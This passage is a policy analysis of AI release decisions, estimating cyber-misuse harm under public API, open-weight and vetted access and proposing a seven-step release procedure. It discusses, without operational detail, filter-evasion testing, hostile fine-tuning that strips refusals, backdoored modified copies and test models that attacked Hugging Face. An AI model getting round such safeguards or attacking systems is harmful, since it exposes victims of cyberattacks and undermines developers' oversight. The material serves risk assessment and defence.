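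| AT2: fraudsters and small ransomware crews | Email fraud, ransomware against small firms | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| AT3: groups that can take over a large company's network | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.009 |
| AT4: highly skilled groups | Unknown flaws in well-defended systems, attacks through software suppliers | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| AT5: states and groups of similar ability | Disrupting critical infrastructure | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.090 |

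The trusted-API factors vary because vetting stops some attackers better than others. Anterola and colleagues set A at 0.01 for low-skilled attackers, who would rarely pass an identity check, and near 1.00 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. They don't give the values of A in between, or any values for C, T, D and L. However, the published factors fit A values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.10, 0.50 and 1.00, with C × T × D constant at 0.09 and L close to zero. For AT3, this gives 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.009.

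If this reconstruction is right, an attacker who gets past vetting can do only 9% of the harm possible through a public API, whether the attacker is an amateur or a state. That seems doubtful, because a state's hackers are probably much better at hiding misuse from the developer.

### One model under three release conditions

Suppose a developer has a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The table uses invented inputs and one pathway for each attacker type. The second column is the number of extra attacks the model makes possible each year, multiplied by their success rate and average loss. The other columns apply the published factors.

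| Attacker type | Extra attacks × success rate × loss | Public API | Open weights | Trusted API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 10 million × 0.10 × $10,000 | $10bn | $20bn | $0.01bn |
| AT2 | 200,000 × 0.20 × $250,000 | $10bn | $20bn | $0.05bn |
| AT3 | 10,000 × 0.50 × $4 million | $20bn | $40bn | $0.18bn |
| AT4 | 400 × 0.10 × $100 million | $4bn | $8bn | $0.18bn |
| AT5 | 2 × 0.10 × $5 billion | $1bn | $2bn | $0.09bn |
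| Total | | $45bn | $90bn | $0.51bn |

The tolerance limit is $1 billion a year, which Anterola and colleagues use as a reference point. They take the figure from California's SB 53, which applies it to damage from a single incident. A model could therefore exceed the annual limit through millions of small frauds without causing a catastrophe as defined in the law.

Only the trusted API is below the limit. To meet the limit, a release condition has to cut harm to 1 ÷ 45, or about 2.2%, of the public-API level, and the trusted API cuts it to 1.1%. On these figures, the developer could give vetted users access but could not sell general access or publish the weights.

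That decision depends on how well the controls work:

| Change to the trusted API | Total | Below $1bn? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.51bn | Yes |
| Vetting admits twice as many attackers of every type except states, which all get in already | $0.93bn | Yes |
| Vetting admits 40% of AT3 attackers instead of 10% | $1.05bn | No |
| Monitoring misses twice as much misuse | $1.02bn | No |
| Leakage is 0.02 for every type instead of zero | $1.41bn | No |

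The decision would change if vetting wrongly admitted about 37% of AT3 groups, rather than 10%. It would also change if leakage reached only about 1.1%, because a leak exposes the model to every attacker, including those who would fail the check. This developer should therefore examine its monitoring and the security of its weights at least as closely as its identity checks.

### Which inputs anyone has measured

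Anterola and colleagues apply the method to Claude Mythos Preview. They estimate $67.9 billion of harm a year through a public API, $135.8 billion with open weights and $0.32 billion through a trusted API. Few of the inputs behind these totals come from outside evidence.

| Input | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year | Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) combined two surveys of victims with data on security spending | The 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion |
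| 60% of AI-enabled AT3 attacks succeed | Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts | Few attempts; multiplying estimates for each stage of an attack gives only 8.4% |
| How the $500 billion divides among attackers | Judgement | The rows were chosen to add up to the total |
| How many extra attacks AI causes, and the other success rates | Judgement | Needs incident data and controlled tests |
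| Exposure factors | Judgement, with no source cited | Needs audits of vetting errors, jailbreaks, stolen accounts and weight security |

The conclusion about the public API is fairly robust. The estimate is $13.6 billion even with the lowest baseline. The central estimate would fall below $1 billion only if AI caused about one seventieth of the extra attacks assumed, with phishing attempts, for example, rising by 0.3% instead of 20%.

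But the total hardly depends on the capability that the simulated attack measures. About 73% of it comes from AT1 and AT2 attacks such as phishing and email fraud. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still account for about $49.9 billion, fifty times the limit. If the calculation were used as a release rule, it would keep even much weaker models off public APIs, so it is a poor guide to which models need special treatment. Anterola and colleagues avoid this problem in their proposed minimum threshold, which doesn't use the dollar estimates and triggers extra safeguards once a model can reliably complete the simulated attack at least some of the time.

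The totals may also be too low because they include only the extra attacks that AI makes possible. If AI also raised the success rate of existing ransomware attacks on large companies from 50% to the 60% assumed for the new ones, the harm from that pathway would rise by $32 billion a year instead of $12 billion under the paper's general formula.

### Whether open weights only double the exposure

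Anterola and colleagues set the factor for open weights above 1 because users are free to copy, alter and automate the model. They don't explain why the factor is exactly 2, or why it is the same for an amateur and a state.

The figure also understates the difference between open weights and the hosted models companies sell, because many of those models have safety filters. Compared with the filtered API in the paper's table, open weights increase exposure by 3.3 times for AT1 and 4.4 times for AT5. The difference may be greater for the most dangerous tasks. OpenAI's general model with ordinary safeguards completed 1.5% of advanced cyber requests, against 95% for its specialist model.

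Cost could widen the gap further. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that a long simulated cyberattack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models aren't equally capable, but an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 70 times as many attempts with the cheaper one.

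The factor may be lower for some attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or the motive to remove an open model's safeguards. Some also can't run a model like Kimi K3, whose developer recommends at least 64 AI processors. But these barriers offer limited protection, because some people have already fine-tuned open models for malicious tasks, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite. A state may gain little from a download if it has a comparable model of its own.

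In the example, these doubts don't affect the decision on open weights, because the factor would have to fall from 2 to about 0.02 before publication met the limit, but they matter for weaker models. With a factor of 2, a model exceeds the limit as a download but not through a public API if its public-API harm is between $0.5 billion and $1 billion. With a factor of 10, that range starts at $0.1 billion. A developer whose model seems safe enough for an API therefore needs a better estimate of the factor than one whose model is far over the limit.

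### One factor for every kind of harm

The calculation applies the same open-weights factor to every cyberattack, although attackers benefit from open weights in different ways. A phishing gang benefits from being able to send millions of messages without a volume limit. A group that needs one working exploit for a power grid benefits more from being able to work undetected. Each pathway should have its own factor for open weights, as it does for the trusted API.

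The factors are even less likely to hold outside cybersecurity. In a biological attack, access to a model may help with planning and design, but the attacker must still obtain materials, work with them and release the result. Anterola and colleagues point out that large gains in the early stages may therefore add little to the chance of a complete attack, although laboratory automation is weakening these barriers. Vetting also works differently in each field. For example, a trained biologist with a genuine university post could pass a check meant to exclude bioterrorists.

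Some harms have no attacker and don't fit any of the five types. For example, Tse and colleagues include unexpected behaviour after fine-tuning and failures in unfamiliar settings among the threats from open weights. Attackers may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The calculation would assign the resulting harm to the closed model, or miss it.

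### Irreversibility, existing models and benefits

The calculation covers one year and has no term for irreversibility. Suppose the developer in the example discovers serious misuse after three months and closes its public API. Attackers would have done about $11 billion of harm by then. If the developer had published the weights instead, attackers could keep using them and do $180 billion of harm over two years, provided they didn't switch to a better model. The harm from open weights would then be 16 times the harm through the API, rather than twice as much.

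Anterola and colleagues compare a world with AI to one without it, so their calculation does not measure marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that from models attackers can already download. Commey reports AISI's July 2026 estimate that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Because the calculation assesses each model separately, it also provides no way to limit the combined effect of many small releases, the problem raised by OpenAI's gpt-oss.

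The calculation also omits the benefits of access, such as the privacy and stability that AISI counts in favour of open weights. Anterola and colleagues also set AI's value to defenders at zero in their main estimate. When they assume that defensive AI prevents all the added AT1 and AT2 harm, about $18 billion remains, so the conclusion about the public API still holds. But this check doesn't account for the tools that defenders also lose when access is narrowed.

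Commey's model includes several of these missing terms. It ranks release policies by their welfare, W:

W(r) = ∫ e^(−ρt) [bᵣ(t) − Hᵣ(t)] dt − Iᵣ

The integral runs from the release into the indefinite future. The benefit and harm of policy r at time t are b and H, the discount rate ρ gives less weight to later effects, and I is a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. Harm depends partly on how quickly attackers and defenders could find a substitute if the developer withheld the model. If well-funded attackers can find one faster than defenders, restricting the model may hold back defenders more than attackers. Low-skilled attackers, who have few other options, gain almost the full benefit of a release, which is another reason to doubt a uniform factor of 2.

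The model can also estimate the value of giving defenders early access. If they put protection in place at rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the weights become public after time τ, the probability that a typical defender is protected before either happens is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's illustrative rates of 2.5 and 0.95 a year give a probability of about 7% for an 11-day delay and about 70% for a full year. A developer could replace those rates with data on how quickly its partners install fixes.

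The best policy in Commey's model depends on the inputs. Open weights with default safeguards came out best in 44% of 2,048 input combinations, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and minimally restricted weights in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities. When Commey narrowed or widened the input ranges, controlled access's share varied from 8% to 32%. Nobody has measured six of the quantities the model requires, including how long attackers take to find a substitute and how often safeguards block legitimate defenders. Commey's model corrects important omissions in the simpler calculation, but it requires even more evidence that developers don't have.

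### Attackers who don't fit on one scale

The five attacker types are based on the assumption that skill, money and the ability to pass vetting rise together. Zhang separately rates six attributes of an attacker, including skill, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels, 29 in all. The money scale runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and the time scale from under a day to more than six months.

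Zhang gives two examples that a single scale would probably put close together. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, with less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory. The researcher knows the subject and can spend months on a plan. The other is a criminal group of five with up to $1 million and good AI skills, but little knowledge of its targets and only a few days to act. The researcher mainly needs help with planning, while the group needs the model to fill gaps in its knowledge.

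The researcher might also pass vetting for biology access, having a real identity and institution, while the group would have to invent a company or buy someone's account. In cybersecurity, a dishonest employee of an accredited testing firm could be almost certain to pass despite having little money and only moderate skill. The published factors give low-skilled attackers a 1% chance of admission, which might be far too low for such a person.

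Splitting the types would also improve the estimate for open weights. An attacker's money determines whether they can rent enough hardware, their technical skill determines whether they can remove safeguards themselves, and their time determines how many attempts they can make. Zhang's levels allow 12,500 combinations, too many to estimate one by one. A developer could instead choose a few profiles that matter for its model and estimate each one's chance of getting access separately from its ability to cause harm. It should include at least one attacker with modest skills and genuine credentials, because the five-type scale is most likely to underestimate such an attacker.

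## What the cases share, where they differ, and a procedure drawn from them

A dollar estimate covers only part of a release decision. The laws and releases of 2025 and 2026 cover other parts, but no single case covers all of them.

| Case | Access modes considered | Evidence used | Who decided | Could anyone undo it? | Safeguards that survive release | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
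| EU AI Act and code of practice | Hosting and download, as part of release strategy | Capability tests, risk tiers, outside evaluators | The developer; the Commission can intervene | Only for hosted models | The code expects resistance to fine-tuning | Full enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's and New York's laws | No distinction | The developer's own framework | The developer | Only for hosted models | Not covered | California's is in force; New York's starts in January 2027 |
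| China's framework 3.0 | Open-source release | Companies' own tests and outside checks | The developer | Only for hosted models | Not specified | Guidance that regulators may use as a yardstick |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Weights | Hostile fine-tuning; comparison with other models | OpenAI | No | Filtered training data, of doubtful effect | Hundreds of versions without refusals |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | Partners, hosted service, weights | Published cyber scores; unpublished safety tests | Z.AI | Until late August | Refusal training, until someone removes it | Wide downloading |
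| Mythos and Fable (Anthropic) | Vetted users; general hosted access | Cyber tests; attempts to evade the filters | Anthropic | Yes | All, because Anthropic hosts the models | Three tiers of vetted access by October |
| Shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Users' nationality, not access mode | A report of a bypass | US Commerce Department | Yes | Not relevant, as customers had no access | Fable 5 returned after 19 days with a new filter |
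| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Partner preview, then general access | Not published | OpenAI, at the government's request | Yes | All, because OpenAI hosts the model | Clearance for a broad launch after 12 days |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | API for an earlier version, then weights | Tests against internal thresholds | Meta | No | Safety training, until someone removes it | Fine-tuning tools on the day of release |

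### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, the developer tested its own model against thresholds it had written, and outsiders saw only part of the evidence. Hacking ability was the reason for holding back Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 and for shutting down Fable 5, so the cases are a weaker guide for a model whose main danger is biological. The restrictions were also short. Anthropic sold a public version of a Mythos-class model after nine weeks, and GLM-5.3, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 were each released or restored in under three weeks.

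A written threshold makes a release decision easier to check, but not necessarily stricter. Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classed it as High capability under its framework, which triggered extra safeguards. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic still restricted access more tightly, admitting about 50 organisations, while OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale.

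Developers rarely publish comparisons of the same model in two access modes, although release decisions depend on them. Anthropic came closest by reporting tests of Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards and of Fable 5 with them. OpenAI and Z.AI published no such comparison for gpt-oss or GLM-5.3.

Developers of open models also learn little about how their models are used after release. The *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face lists 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, but not what people do with them. In August, Axios reported that researchers at Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. Without logs, a developer can't easily tell whether its own weights were used in such an attack.

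### Where the cases differ

The burden of proof varies. The EU's code requires a developer to justify a release by showing that the risk is acceptable, while California and New York require it only to follow its own framework. In 2024, NTIA advised the government to gather evidence before restricting open weights, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 before examining the bypass with Anthropic.

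Even under the EU's approach, a developer could adopt a template safety framework and still have no evidence that its model was safe to publish. METR (2025) published a sample framework, drawn mainly from the EU code and partly from California's law, and warned that it did not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

There is more agreement on measuring added risk, but not on the starting point. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus on judging openness by marginal risk. In practice, the baselines differ widely:

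| Rule or assessment | What the model is compared with |
|---|---|
| California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk | Public information from sources other than foundation models |
| OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biology | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for cyberattacks | A world without generative AI |
| OpenAI's marginal-risk test for gpt-oss | Open and closed models of mid-2025 |

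A fixed baseline such as 2021 stops small increases from adding up over many releases. A current baseline doesn't.

None of the cases put benefits and risks on the same scale. Z.AI counted the flaws its models had found, and Anthropic measured how often its filters interrupted users, but neither figure shows how much risk the benefit would justify. Tse and colleagues tell developers to weigh the added benefit of openness against the added risk, and they expect developers to reach different conclusions about the same model.

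The rules also treat access mode inconsistently. The EU's code requires developers to consider it, while the two state laws treat an API and a download alike. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's review covers only certain closed models so far. If so, open-weight releases, which are the hardest to reverse, get the least federal scrutiny. Tse and colleagues are stricter on open models, counting them as dangerous at a lower level of ability, but their framework is voluntary.

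### A release procedure in seven steps

No law sets out the procedure below, and no company has adopted it. It combines practices from different cases and adds steps that the cases lacked. Headings mark the steps for which the cases offer no reliable method.

The running example is the hypothetical hacking model from the dollar calculation. It would cause an estimated $45 billion of harm a year through a public API, $90 billion as open weights and $0.51 billion through a trusted API, against a limit of $1 billion. The test results below are invented too.

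### Step 1: List the access modes and groups

The developer can start with the three choices that Kembery and colleagues describe: what to share, what people may do with it, and who gets access. It should list each set of safeguards as a separate option, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model but gave people very different abilities. The list should also cover the developer's own staff and test environments, since the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Downloads for vetted researchers should be grouped with open weights rather than with vetted API access, because LLaMA's weights leaked.

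For the hacking model, the developer considers four options for outsiders:

- the full model on its own servers, for vetted users;
- a public API that passes cyber requests to an older, weaker model;
- an ordinary public API;
- open weights.

Staff may use the model only in an isolated environment. The developer rules out a fine-tuning API for now because nobody can reliably detect disguised training data.

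### Step 2: Test the model as each mode would expose it (unreliable for open weights)

For a hosted model, testers should try to evade the filters, as outsiders did with Fable 5. For open weights, they should first train the model to be as harmful as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues also propose merging the model with other models, pruning it (deleting parts of the network) and quantising it (storing the weights less precisely). Later attackers may still do better than the testers.

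The computing budget and the number of attempts can change a test's result. Anterola and colleagues report that AI agents got up to 59% further in a simulated attack when testers raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. They also note that 2 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. Developers should therefore fix the budget and the number of attempts in advance, and allow a larger budget when testing for open weights, because no provider will cap an attacker's use.

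Without filters, the hacking model completes a simulated network attack in 5 of 10 attempts, and in 8 of 10 after hostile fine-tuning. On the filtered public API, testers who try to evade the filter complete 30 of 1,000 harmful tasks.

### Step 3: Compare it with what is already available

Before release, a developer can test existing models on the tasks it gives its new model, as Anthropic did after the Fable 5 shutdown. It should compare each skill separately, because GLM-5.3's results were uneven. It should also fine-tune the rival open models for attack, which OpenAI did not do when it assessed gpt-oss.

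Suppose a free model is already as useful as the hacking model for phishing and small-scale fraud, but can't build the exploits that more serious attacks require. The developer can then leave phishing and small-scale fraud out of its estimate of added harm. The remaining estimate is $25 billion a year through a public API, $50 billion as open weights and $0.45 billion through a trusted API.

The developer also needs a fixed capability threshold above which a model must have extra safeguards. The hacking model exceeds the minimum threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, so it needs those safeguards whatever other models can do.

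### Step 4: Decide which safeguards still work (unreliable for open weights)

A developer that publishes weights should assume that attackers will run the model without its filters, logs, account bans or refusals. In July 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models it had evaluated, but added that people who host an open model themselves can bypass the safeguards. Some safeguards fail even without tampering. When CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits.

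The effects of filtering training data may persist after a model's weights are published, but filtering has worked unevenly. Tse and colleagues conclude that estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for open weights than for an API, and they want developers to report that uncertainty.

Developers can measure hosted safeguards more directly through the audits that Anterola and colleagues recommend. These audits should also check whether customers are getting access for someone else.

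For the hacking model, no safeguard reduces the $50 billion for open weights. The filtered API lets through 3% of harmful tasks, which leaves $0.75 billion of the $25 billion. Vetted access stays at $0.45 billion if the identity checks and monitoring work as well as the calculation assumes.

### Step 5: Choose the widest access with acceptable residual risk (no reliable method)

The limit should apply to all the access a developer grants, combined, because attackers can use whichever route is open. The filtered API and vetted access are each below the $1 billion limit, but together they come to $1.2 billion. The developer therefore opens vetted access first, since defenders gain most from the full model, and retrains the filter before opening the public API.

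In a second test, people trying to evade the filter complete 10 of 1,000 tasks. The harm through the filtered API falls to $0.25 billion and the total to $0.70 billion. Ten successes in 1,000 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%, which would bring the total to $0.91 billion. The developer can therefore open the public API too. Harm would be 25 times the limit with an ordinary API and 50 times the limit with open weights, so the developer rejects both.

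The arithmetic looks more exact than it is, because none of the cases justifies a limit of $1 billion or provides a way to decide how much risk a given benefit is worth. Until such a method exists, the developer can ask whether a safer option would provide most of the same benefit. For example, if researchers want the weights to study the model's internals, a monitored sandbox might serve many of them.

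### Step 6: Set the evidence for widening or withdrawing access (no reliable method)

Anthropic tied wider release of Mythos-class models to a working filter, which outsiders could test. That is a better condition than Z.AI's fixed date or the unstated condition for GPT-5.6. A delay also has to be long enough for defenders to prepare, and they are often slower than attackers. According to The Next Web, a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't.

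The developer of the hacking model decides to reconsider open weights once a maliciously fine-tuned version would add less than $1 billion of harm a year. This could happen because defenders repair the systems the model can break into or because other free models catch up. Only the repairs make the world safer, so the developer also requires that software maintainers have fixed a stated share of the flaws the model found.

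The developer sets the trigger for withdrawing the filtered API at evasion succeeding on 2.2% of tasks, above which total harm exceeds $1 billion. If evasion passed that rate, the developer would send all programming requests to the older model until it had repaired the filter. Translators and novelists could keep working, unlike Fable 5's users in June.

Open weights can't have such a trigger. Tse and colleagues write that if a published model later proves unacceptably dangerous, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. A developer should therefore agree in advance with hosting sites on how they will remove dangerous versions, and decide which organisations to warn.

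Nobody has established how long a hosted stage should last, or which results from it predict what people will do with the weights.

### Step 7: Record the decision

Kembery and Reed suggest a long report on the tests, the risks and benefits, and the circumstances that would change the decision, with a short public version in the style of a model card. Both documents would have helped outsiders judge the releases of gpt-oss and GPT-5.6. The record should include the options the developer rejected. For open weights, the developer should publish the record before the weights can be downloaded.

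The short version for the hacking model could look like this:

| Option | Added harm a year | Decision | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model for vetted users | $0.45bn | Open now | An audit finds that more attackers pass the checks or escape monitoring |
| Public API with cyber requests sent to an older model | $0.25bn, down from $0.75bn | Open after the second test | Evasion succeeds on more than 2.2% of tasks |
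| Ordinary public API | $25bn | Reject | Added harm without the filter falls far enough to keep the total below $1bn |
| Open weights | $50bn | Withhold | Added harm after hostile fine-tuning falls below $1bn, and maintainers have fixed the stated share of flaws |

### Checks for organisations that use someone else's weights

The UK's AISI counts it as an advantage of open models that no provider can change or discontinue them. For the same reason, no provider can repair a copy that an organisation runs itself. An organisation that hosts or adapts a model therefore takes over part of the developer's job, and should check the following before putting the model into service:

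1. Source. A modified copy may lack the original's refusals or contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. The developer's own page is the safest place to download from.
2. Licence. Tse and colleagues warn that restrictions on the original model often disappear when people upload modified versions, so the organisation should read the original licence as well. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, for example, the security review in that model's licence doesn't apply to companies that build the model into a specific feature of a product.
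3. Independent tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. A company offering GLM-5.2 to the public would need its own filters for both.
4. Controls. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring, adversarial testing and policy enforcement as the user's responsibility. A classifier helps against accidents and unskilled abusers. A company that sells access can also check customers' identities and close accounts, which the original developer can't do for it.
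5. Changes. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals by accident. The organisation should repeat its safety tests after each round of fine-tuning or compression, and whenever it connects the model to a new tool, such as a browser.
6. Updates. Someone in the organisation should watch for reports of flaws and install corrected versions.
7. Legal duties. In the EU, the organisation should check whether its modification passes the one-third compute threshold for becoming a provider. Staying below the threshold doesn't exempt it from the separate rules for AI systems.
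8. Stopping. The organisation should decide in advance what would make it switch the model off, who can give the order, and whom to tell. A hosting company also needs a way for outsiders to report dangerous models and a rule for when to remove them.
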